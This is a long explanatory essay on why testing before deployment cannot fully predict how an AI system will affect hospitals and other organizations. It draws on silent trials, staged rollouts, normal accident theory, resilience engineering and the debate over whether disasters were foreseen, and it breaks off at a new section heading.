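# Limits of pre-deployment prediction for AI embedded in complex organizations

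## What it means to predict an AI system's effects before it is used

Organizations usually test an AI system before they let it influence real decisions or people, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. Hospitals, public agencies and technology companies use these evaluations to decide whether to adopt or release a system, and they often treat the results as a forecast of what will happen in use. The forecast can be wrong even when the test was sound, because an AI system has its effects through people, rules, incentives and routines, which together with the technology form a sociotechnical system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that testing can identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in a complex social setting. Some theorists make the stronger claim that organizations are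 unpredictable in principle.

### An alert on its way to the ward

A hypothetical hospital wants earlier warning when a patient is about to deteriorate, so its data team trains a model on past records. Once in use, the model will give each patient a score every hour and alert the patient's nurse if the score is above a chosen threshold. The team first tests the model offline, meaning without connecting it to a live system, on old records kept out of training, and the model does very well.

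Next the team runs a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases but the people making decisions do not see its outputs or do not act on them. The team connects the model to the live records and hides its output from the staff. Performance drops because the patients are older than those in the stored records and one laboratory has changed the units in which it reports a blood test. Both are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and the cases it receives in use. After repairs, the hospital begins a staged rollout. It turns the alert on in two wards, then in six, then in all twenty, and decides at each stage whether to continue or stop.

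Ward staff change how they work in response to the alert. Some nurses reach sick patients sooner. Others, after a run of false alarms, dismiss the alert without opening the chart, and a few skip a routine check on any patient who has no alert. Such changes, including workarounds and reliance, are called adaptation. Once all twenty wards have the alert, the hospital's emergency team gets so many calls that it arrives later than it used to, although the model performs as it did in the silent trial and the team works as fast as before. The delay is an example of emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and does not appear when any part is tested alone.

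The hospital finds the delay through post-market monitoring, the planned collection and review of evidence about a system after release (some laws define the term more narrowly). A nurse has also filed an incident report, a record of a particular harm or malfunction. Ten such reports are hard to interpret without the exposure, the amount of use, which is needed to calculate a rate. Ten reports would be alarming if the system had issued 500 alerts but might not be if it had issued 500,000. Months later, a software update raises every dialysis patient's score, and the hospital returns to the earlier version, a step called rollback.

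### What the laboratory numbers mean

Managers at the invented hospital would probably have seen the offline result as a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the alert reached 0.93. Managers would know how well the model ranks patients, but not how many alerts a ward will get or how many will be correct, because those numbers also depend on the threshold and on how common the condition is.

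Two other measures better reflect what a nurse experiences: sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the alert flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who will not. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients on a high-risk ward, where one in ten deteriorates, and to 1,000 on a general ward, where one in a hundred does.

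| Per 1,000 patients | High-risk ward (10%) | General ward (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 8 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| All alerts | 170 | 107 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7% |

The model is the same in both columns, but nearly half the alerts are right on the high-risk ward, while nurses on the general ward answer about twelve false alarms for every true one. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, positive predictive value equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), so it falls as *p* falls, even if *s* and *f* stay the same. Many medical conditions are much rarer than one in a hundred. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report lung cancer in 0.6% of 93,326 chest X-rays.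 At that rate, the hypothetical alert would be right about one time in 22.

### Three things a test might predict

People who cite a test result may be predicting any of three things: the model's outputs on known kinds of cases, the performance of people who work with the model, or the effect on the organization and those it serves. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation similarly, into capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The researchers call capability evaluation critical but insufficient, since harm also depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and under which circumstances. Most of the published evaluations of generative AI they surveyed were capability evaluations.

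Evidence about a model's outputs is not enough to predict its effect on outcomes. On the high-risk ward, the model sends 80 correct alerts. Suppose that for 50 of those patients, a nurse had already noticed the trouble and called a doctor. Of the remaining 30, staff reach 20 in time to act, and earlier treatment changes the course of illness for five. The alert has then helped five patients in 1,000, and staff have also spent hours on 90 false alarms. The offline test measured the 80 correct alerts, but not how many of those patients nurses would already have noticed, how many staff would reach in time, or how many would benefit. Those numbers depend on how observant the nurses already were, on staffing and on the treatment itself. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, call this kind of path from output to outcome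 a linking mechanism. They propose that organizations write it down before deployment and mark which parts they can infer from model outputs and which they must observe in use. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) makes a related distinction between the technical difficulty of a task and the organizational difficulty of doing it.

Some studies have directly tested whether good model outputs lead to good decisions by the people using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group that relied mostly on internet searches or their own knowledge did better.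 The transcripts show that users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. Users then failed to include good suggestions in their answers. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the shortfall. The models date from 2024 and the illnesses were imaginary, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. But neither problem depends on the model's medical knowledge, and a test that gives the model a complete description of the case will miss both.

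Other users have gained a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 participants, students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% without one. Results for doctors fall in between. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two trials. In one, GPT-4 brought no statistically significant gain in diagnostic reasoning. In the other, from 2026, AI improved on conventional resources, but doctors with AI showed no clear advantage over AI alone. A score for the model alone is therefore not enough to determine whether it will help or hinder the people who use it, or by how much.

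In the X-ray trial, AI sped up reports without detectably speeding up diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues randomly assigned days at five English hospital trusts to have AI move suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue or not. Prioritization cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days either way. Time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference well within chance. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the reports did not speed up enough to change what followed, perhaps because the hospitals had little capacity to report at once and arrange the next tests. They add that nobody could have predicted this with certainty. In an earlier, smaller study under similar constraints, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to CT, and the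 median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

Few studies measure an AI system's effects. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) classified 11,628 records on language models in medicine and found that 2.5% used a randomized, controlled or prospective design. The median randomized trial tested a model that was already 21 months old at publication. Slow research explains only part of this lag. Among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, but 62% of the trials tested a family that its developer had discontinued. A hospital choosing a current model will mostly find evidence about its outputs rather than its effects.

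### What each safeguard can observe

The invented hospital went through an offline test, a silent trial, a staged rollout, monitoring and a rollback. Medical researchers often recommend more steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds validation at other sites before the silent trial and a randomized trial after it. The steps come in sequence because each one exposes something the previous one could not, though failures usually do more harm at later steps.

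Offline tests are inexpensive and endanger nobody, and a team can repeat them on thousands of stored cases, but they leave out the live system. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery had an offline AUROC of 0.90. In a silent trial in 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, as Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial*. The model had flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% but its predictions were useless for deciding who needed surgery. The team first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs brought the AUROC to 0.85.

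In a second silent trial, with a retrained model, the AUROC rose to 0.91. But the sensitivity and specificity that Kwong and colleagues list for the two trials imply that positive predictive value fell from about 34% to about 20%. It fell because obstructed kidneys made up 26% of the first group and 11% of the second.

Silent trials can also uncover mistakes in how researchers assembled their data. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside electronic medical records, gives the example of a study group whose exclusion rules depend on later events. A team might, for instance, have excluded everyone who went home within a day, though no one knows at admission who will. But since nobody acts on the outputs, a silent trial cannot show whether acting on them helps. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that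 silent running can establish local accuracy and the expected number of alerts, but measuring the effect on outcomes requires a causal comparison. Many silent trials measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them and finds that most report AUROC and similar measures, while far fewer check outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true.

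Staged rollout is the first step at which staff act on the outputs, so it is the first that can reveal how they adapt. It can also supply the missing comparison, because wards still waiting for the alert show what would have happened without it. The early stages can miss problems because they involve few alerts and few wards. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 alerts has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the first 1,000. Some effects, such as the overloading of the emergency team, may not occur until most wards have joined.

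Monitoring extends observation over more time and more use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system in at least partial operation, so it should begin with the first ward to use the system. The paper sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they often did not know what to measure, or what to do once an anomaly appeared.

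Even good measurements can mislead after release. Suppose the hypothetical alert works far better than in the calculation above, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 80 patients it correctly flags. The records will then show 50 deteriorations among 170 alerts, plus the 20 that the model missed. Measured positive predictive value drops from 47% to 29%, and measured sensitivity from 80% to 71%. A reviewer who thought the model was getting worse might switch off an alert that was preventing harm. Poursoltan and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, which is one reason to keep a comparison group after the rollout begins.

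Rolling back an update is mainly a remedy, but it can also help identify the cause of a fault. If the fault disappears, the update probably caused it; if the fault persists, the cause lies elsewhere. Rollback restores the software but doesn't reverse the ways staff adapted to the new version, so nurses who dropped a routine check may not resume it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

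### Five questions for any deployment

The same five questions apply to AI deployments in settings as varied as hospitals, welfare offices and public roads: what the people responsible predicted, what happened, what revealed the difference, how long that took, and whether anyone had warned of it.

Most of the answers are unusually clear for the X-ray trial. Its designers planned for a ten-day cut in the time to diagnosis but found no reliable cut. Random assignment of days revealed the difference by giving them ordinary days for comparison. The first X-rays date from July 2023 and the results from March 2026, 32 months later. It is harder to say whether anyone had warned of this, as in most cases, because almost any failure has some earlier caution that looks like a prediction in hindsight. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and technologies, had found too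 little evidence to recommend AI for reading chest X-rays. That was a sound reason to run a trial, but NICE had not predicted that faster reports would leave the wait for a CT scan unchanged.

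## The argument that outcomes cannot be predicted, and the reply that many were foreseen

Woznitza and colleagues wrote that nobody could have predicted with certainty how faster X-ray reports would affect the wait for a diagnosis. Resilience engineers, who study how people keep hazardous work going when something unexpected happens, would expect such surprises almost every time an organization adopts a new tool. Their argument comes from research on aviation, nuclear power and medicine, most of it older than modern AI. Other safety researchers who have examined many of the same accidents reply that somebody usually saw the danger beforehand and the organization did not act.

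### How a new tool changes the work around it

*Anticipating the Effects of Technological Change* (Woods and Dekker, 2000) describes a pattern that *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) sets out step by step. A new tool's capabilities raise the demands on its users, quicken the pace of work and make parts of the operation more interdependent. Clumsy features add further complications. Practitioners still have to meet their goals, so they exploit what is useful and work around what is not. The designers did not intend the complications or the workarounds, and are surprised by both. Occasionally an incomplete or brittle workaround fails, and an accident follows. Because the workarounds had hidden the complications, reviewers tend to blame the accident on human error.

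The first step relies on what Woods calls the law of stretched systems, which is that people soon use any improvement to get more work, or faster work, out of the same operation. Woods quotes a review of Gulf War equipment which found that much of it was meant to reduce fatigue and simplify the operator's task, but that commanders used virtually every advance to ask operators to do more. In the hypothetical hospital, an alert that saved each nurse half an hour a shift might lead managers to give each nurse another patient. The results of a test run under the old staffing might then no longer apply to the ward.

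Woods argues that designers miss this because they believe in the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over one task while everything else stays the same. Woods treats any claim about a new tool as a hypothesis about how people, technology and work will interact. Observers who compare these hypotheses with what happens in practice find that they are often quite wrong.

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel attributes the error to a mistaken picture of the work. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that he distinguishes "work as imagined" by designers and managers from "work as done" by pilots and technicians. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, gives an example from air traffic control, where a standard instruction to an arriving aircraft takes 4.7 seconds to say and the abbreviated version that controllers actually use takes 3.0. With 14 transmissions per arrival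 and 50 arrivals an hour, saving even one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. The shortcut breaks a safety rule but helps the airport handle its traffic. Testing a speech-recognition system only on the official phrases would give a misleading result.

Hollnagel thinks work unavoidably departs from how it was planned. Nobody can fully specify the conditions of work in advance, and time, staff and information run short, so people adjust. These approximate adjustments explain both why everyday work mostly succeeds and why it sometimes goes wrong. Plans for new technology are vague about the conditions of work. Several futures are always possible, the evidence for any one of them may be thin, and its advocates can be overconfident.

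### Small failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, he starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, so engineers add alarms, backups and buffers. Now and then two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat these safeguards. In *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes Perrow's example of two faults that together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. Perrow calls a system's tendency to produce such combinations interactive complexity.

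Whether the trouble then spreads depends on coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and there is little slack. The two properties vary independently, as some of Perrow's examples show.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | Assembly lines | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, welfare agencies | Nuclear plants |

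Perrow expects "normal" accidents, meaning rare but inescapable ones, only where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Perrow lists hospitals among the systems that have both properties. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect a runaway accident from an AI system in a welfare office than from one in a hospital.

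The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, the operators followed their training, and the situation got worse. Perrow (1999) adds in *Normal Accidents* that further safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. For example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster.

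The physician Richard Cook made a similar argument about medicine in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He writes that every complex system contains many small flaws but keeps running because it has backups and people compensate. The flaws change constantly as technology and work organization change, so an inspection captures only those present that day. New technology often removes frequent, minor failures and introduces rare, serious ones. People focus on the expected benefits, and the new failures are hard to foresee. They are also hard to trace afterwards, since the organization may have made several more changes before the first one occurs. If Cook is right, a new system can reduce everyday errors and look like a success for years while making a disaster more likely.

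### Feedback and cascades

Complexity theorists reach a related conclusion from more general premises. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, adopt Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way. Simon wrote that even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, "it is not a trivial matter to ...". Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems and their surroundings fit this description, mainly because of feedback and cascades.

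Feedback occurs when a prediction changes what it predicts. Algorithms that estimate house prices can influence what sellers ask and buyers pay, and those prices then enter the next estimates. Feedback alone does not make the result unpredictable. Suppose an estimate is 10% too high, it makes actual prices too high by *a* times that error, and the next estimate copies those prices. After *n* rounds the error is 10*aⁿ* percent. After four rounds, it is below 1% if *a* is 0.5 but above 20% if *a* is 1.2. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strong the feedback is, and an organization can sometimes measure that on a small scale before it commits to the system.

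In a cascade, damage to a few parts of one network spreads to other networks. A power cut can take down internet connections, which can cause further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues see the same danger in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. A minor defect in one model can appear in all the products built on it, so failures that look separate may share a cause.

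Their account also gives an example of something researchers can predict. As developers add data, computing power and model size, a model's average error on its training task falls along a smooth curve that researchers have charted. Predicting which abilities the model will gain along the way is much harder.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI's effects in organizations are unpredictable can mean three things. The strongest reading is that no useful forecast is possible. A more moderate one is that nobody can predict particular events, only the kinds of events to expect and roughly how often they will happen. The weakest is that testing alone is not enough to predict the effects. The premises above support these readings to very different degrees.

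Woods, Dekker and Hollnagel give good grounds for saying that testing alone is not enough. The claim can be supported without complexity theory, because it needs only the premise that after a tool arrives, people change their work in ways that affect the outcome. Studies of order-entry software in hospitals have found such changes, and even a silent trial will miss them.

Perrow and Cook argue for more than this, but their arguments fit the moderate reading better than the boldest one. Both say that particular combinations of failures will surprise everyone, but they also predict a kind of event, and Perrow predicts where it will occur. He recommends abandoning some technologies, which would make no sense if nobody could forecast anything about them. He also cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in petroleum plants and found support for his theory. Woods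 generalizes too, writing that designers who ignore the regularities of human work face consequences that "accrue predictably". The law of stretched systems is also a forecast, and a manager could use it before a launch.

Kolt and colleagues also take a moderate position. They doubt that anyone can forecast the precise course of an AI cascade, but they advise regulators to learn the typical patterns and act early on incomplete evidence. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone knows how bad the disease will be. Harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of early precautions is usually only additive. To apply this advice, a regulator must still predict which AI systems are connected closely enough for harm to spread.

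Few writers claim outright that no useful forecast is possible. Paz (2025) comes close in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that risk-based regulation of AI fails for an "ontological" reason rather than for lack of knowledge. In Paz's view, finer categories and better data would not help, because companies and users keep adapting to the rules. But Paz also calls the movement of harm from regulated to unregulated areas a "predictable failure mode" and recommends simulations to explore how people might respond. Proving that no useful forecast is possible would require showing that small, unmeasurable differences grow until they dominate every outcome people care about. Simon's definition does not imply this, since "not trivial" does not mean "impossible". Perrow's normal accident theory does not imply it either, because it concerns rare disasters, and a hospital that accepts the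 theory can still estimate how many alerts a ward will get next week.

### Two experiments that measured unpredictability

Historical cases cannot settle how predictable social outcomes are, because each happened only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) repeated the same social process several times. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, so any difference between them beyond ordinary sampling variation came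 from the influence of earlier visitors on later ones.

The worlds produced different rankings. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among people who chose without seeing the counts, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs sorted by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, hits became bigger and harder to predict. But the best songs, as judged by people choosing alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Social influence widened the gap between hits and flops in every world. An analyst with perfect information about the songs and the listeners could have predicted this wider gap but not which songs would win.

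Something similar could happen in a hospital, since nurses watch what their colleagues do with a new alert. If a respected nurse on one ward dismisses the first few alerts and a respected nurse on another takes them seriously, two wards with identical software and similar patients might settle into opposite habits. This is a reason to start a rollout on several wards instead of one. Music Lab's numbers do not transfer to hospitals, because its visitors were strangers making free choices with almost nothing at stake, and no manager intervened when a mediocre song became popular. Hospitals have training, protocols and supervisors, all of which can make wards' habits more alike again. The sorting result suggests that organizations can influence predictability too, by deciding how much users see of one another's choices.

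The second experiment tested how well anyone can predict individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organizers gave competing research teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth year. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's persistence, whether the family had suffered material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken job training. The teams also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families to train their models. The organizers withheld the rest and scored the predictions against a hidden portion of them.

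They scored entries with a version of *R*²:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the training average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on predicting the same value for every family. Among entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, the best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables that a sociologist might have picked in advance. Different techniques tended to make large errors on the same families.

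These results are a warning for any agency that wants to score individual people. They do not prove that the missing information is unknowable, because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and the surveys may have left out what mattered. Totals can also be predicted well even when individual outcomes cannot. Suppose each of 1,000 families has a 6% chance of eviction and nobody can tell which ones will be evicted. If the evictions are independent, the expected total is 60 with a standard deviation of about 7.5, so a forecast of 45 to 75 would be right about 95% of the time.

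The weak point in that reassurance is its assumption that the families are independent. With *n* families, probability *p* and an average correlation *ρ* between any two families, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of just 0.01, from a shared landlord or a local recession, raises the standard deviation from 7.5 to about 25. For the same reason, the cascades that Kolt and colleagues describe could make rates, as well as particular events, harder to forecast. An organization that knows how often a fault occurs on average may still be unprepared for a week when it occurs in many places at once.

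### The reply that people knew

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the view that these disasters were freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions. Their best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a degraded condition as normal because nothing has gone visibly wrong yet.

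Kroll and colleagues sort such failures into six "unlearned lessons", and several of their cases concern forecasts. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in important respects in the airliner, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Boeing had used a good result in one setting as a forecast for another, as a hospital does when it relies on another hospital's validation study.

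In other cases, people reduced their own safety margins or shifted the blame. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost the vessel. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. But the automated system had also failed to recognize the woman, and people are poor at supervising a machine that usually works.

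Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, make the same complaint about computing in general. They distinguish harms that nobody could have foreseen from harms that nobody tried to foresee, which they call "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward employees for writing code and universities reward publications, so few people spend time on what might go wrong. People who will live with a technology can often see its harms easily, but its makers seldom ask them. This limit on prediction differs from the one Perrow describes, and organizations could foresee more of these harms by paying people to look for them.

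The evidence for the reply is uneven. Silicon Valley Bank is a strong case, because the forecast was written before the event and named the right cause. A widely used healthcare algorithm is a weaker case. It estimated patients' medical needs from their past costs, and because less has been spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, it underestimated how sick they were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it. A careful reviewer could probably have found the problem, but Kroll and colleagues do not report that one did. One of their six lessons, that safe components do not make a safe system, gives considerable support to the argument that outcomes cannot be predicted. They illustrate it with Chernobyl, which they attribute to interactions among parts that were working as the designers had imagined.

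Perrow judges Chernobyl more harshly than Kroll and colleagues do, classing it with Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as an avoidable accident in which designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. Only a minority of accidents are "normal" in Perrow's sense, so most of the reply's famous examples do not count against the theory. The two sides disagree about cases such as Three Mile Island. Perrow holds that nobody had conceived of the combination of failures that caused it, whereas Kroll and colleagues list it under poor risk perception because knowledge of the plant's maintenance was scattered among different people.

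That disagreement is partly about what it means for an organization to know something. An engineer may know that a valve is shut and a manager may know that a gauge is unreliable, while nobody knows both. Even when one person has all the facts, being allowed to speak is not enough to ensure that they affect the decision. Kroll and colleagues point to experiments in which teams assigned someone to argue the opposing case, which had limited effect when that person did not sincerely disagree. People who rely on an organization's forecasts gain almost nothing from knowledge that never reaches the decision.

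### Looking for dangerous interactions in advance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, takes the reply further than Kroll and colleagues, who mostly describe hazards that people already knew. She argues that engineers can search systematically for unknown ones. She also disputes Hollnagel's contrast between "Safety-I", which studies what goes wrong, and "Safety-II", which studies how everyday work goes right. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) objects that Safety-I bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The two sides differ less in practice than the tone suggests, since *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022) recommends combining the two approaches and keeping most existing methods.

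Leveson's own approach treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen without any component failing if one part of a system gives an instruction that is unsafe in the circumstances or lacks the information to give a better one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a method for finding such situations before they occur, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions, or hazards, that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action might come about.

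Applied to the hypothetical hospital, the method would probably have exposed the overloaded emergency team. The loss is a death that treatment could have prevented, and the hazard is a deteriorating patient who waits too long for the team. One control action is a nurse's call for help. A call for a patient who does not need the team can be dangerous, because the team may then be busy when another patient needs it. The diagram would also show that the data team sets the alert threshold but never learns how long the emergency team takes to arrive. An analyst could see all this before the first ward switched the alert on, and before anyone had collected data on how nurses respond.

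The analysis would not show whether the trouble starts at six wards or at twenty. That depends on how many nurses call the team after an alert, which nobody knows until nurses start responding to alerts. Leveson considers the probabilities of such events unknowable and designed the approach to work without them. STPA can therefore identify the kinds of failure to expect, but people have to observe the system in use to learn how often they happen. If the failures are very rare, as with robotaxis, this takes an enormous amount of use.

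Perrow's warning about safeguards applies to any remedy the analysis might suggest. Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues accept, that an added control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. A redesign that eliminates the hazard is better still, because it makes the system safer and simpler.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unsettled. An analysis is valid only within the boundary that the analysts draw. An analyst who leaves the emergency team off the diagram, for example, will not find the overload. The more detailed an analysis is, the more easily managers may mistake it for proof of safety. How well the method suits AI is also an open question, because developers specify much of a model's behaviour through examples rather than explicit rules.

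### What hindsight does to warnings

Cook's answer to anyone who says that people knew is hindsight bias. Once observers know how events turned out, the signs that pointed to that outcome seem far more obvious than they were at the time. Cook considers this bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975). Participants read about an obscure historical conflict and judged how likely its possible outcomes had been. Those who had been told which outcome supposedly occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not. Instructing them to ignore that knowledge did not remove the effect.

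Hindsight can affect professional inspectors too. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had a gas leak like the one at Bhopal, though much less harmful. According to Perrow, government inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the leak, but came back afterwards and called it an accident waiting to happen.

A second problem is that investigators study disasters and seldom the uneventful days. Perrow observes that if they find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant, they blame A and B, and nobody checks the plants that had both and never had an accident. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, in *Behind Human Error*, likewise discuss deficiencies that can exist for a long time without causing an accident. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the potential to be as deadly as the one at Bhopal, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were absent each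 time.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 projects end in disaster, and someone gave a serious warning beforehand about nine of those 10 and 30% of the 990 that turned out fine.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No disaster | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

An investigator who reads only the files on the disasters will find a warning in nine out of ten and conclude that people knew. But across the same projects, managers received 306 warnings, and only 9 of them, or about 3%, came before a disaster.

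This weakens the claim of Kroll and colleagues but does not defeat it. In the invented example, projects with a warning are about 20 times as likely to end in disaster as projects without one, so the warnings are very informative even though most of them are false. Whether to act also depends on how much harm a pause would do compared with a disaster. If a pause reliably prevents the disaster and does a fiftieth as much harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 2%. A warning that implies a 3% chance is then enough to make going ahead wrong, even though the manager can reasonably expect the project to be fine.

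Warnings that helped prevent failures are also easy to overlook in hindsight. Before the year 2000, many people predicted that computers would fail when the date changed. Organizations repaired and tested their systems on a huge scale, and the failures that occurred were isolated. Perrow credits the repairs but also concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs, so it remains unclear how much of the warning was correct.

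Warnings are stronger evidence of foresight when they were written down before the event, named a mechanism, and came from a source that had not also issued dozens of false alarms. The Silicon Valley Bank stress test meets the first two conditions, as do the Challenger engineers' objections, which concerned low temperatures that did turn out to matter. A general remark that a new technology might have unintended effects meets only the first.

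Organizations can deliberately create better evidence of this sort. In a premortem, a team imagines before launch that its project has already failed and writes down why, which lets people voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Kroll and colleagues also describe how engineers who run large websites agree with management on an "error budget", an amount of failure beyond which the engineers may delay new features. Executives can usually override the limit, but they must do so openly and explain themselves afterwards. Woods, in *Resilience is a Verb*, lists the usual explanations organizations give for not preparing: surprises are rare, the record is improving, and the people involved did not follow the rules. A limit agreed before launch makes these excuses harder to use.

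## How hospital staff adapted to order-entry software and AI-assisted colonoscopy

In the 2000s, several American children's hospitals bought order-entry software from the same vendor and got different results, which makes them a good test of Woods's argument about new tools. Doctors use this software, known as computerized physician order entry, instead of paper to order drugs and tests. It is not AI, but the hospitals counted deaths as well as errors, and staff described in detail how their work had changed. More recently, doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths in the bowel seemed to find fewer of them when it was switched off.

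### Deaths after a six-day rollout in Pittsburgh

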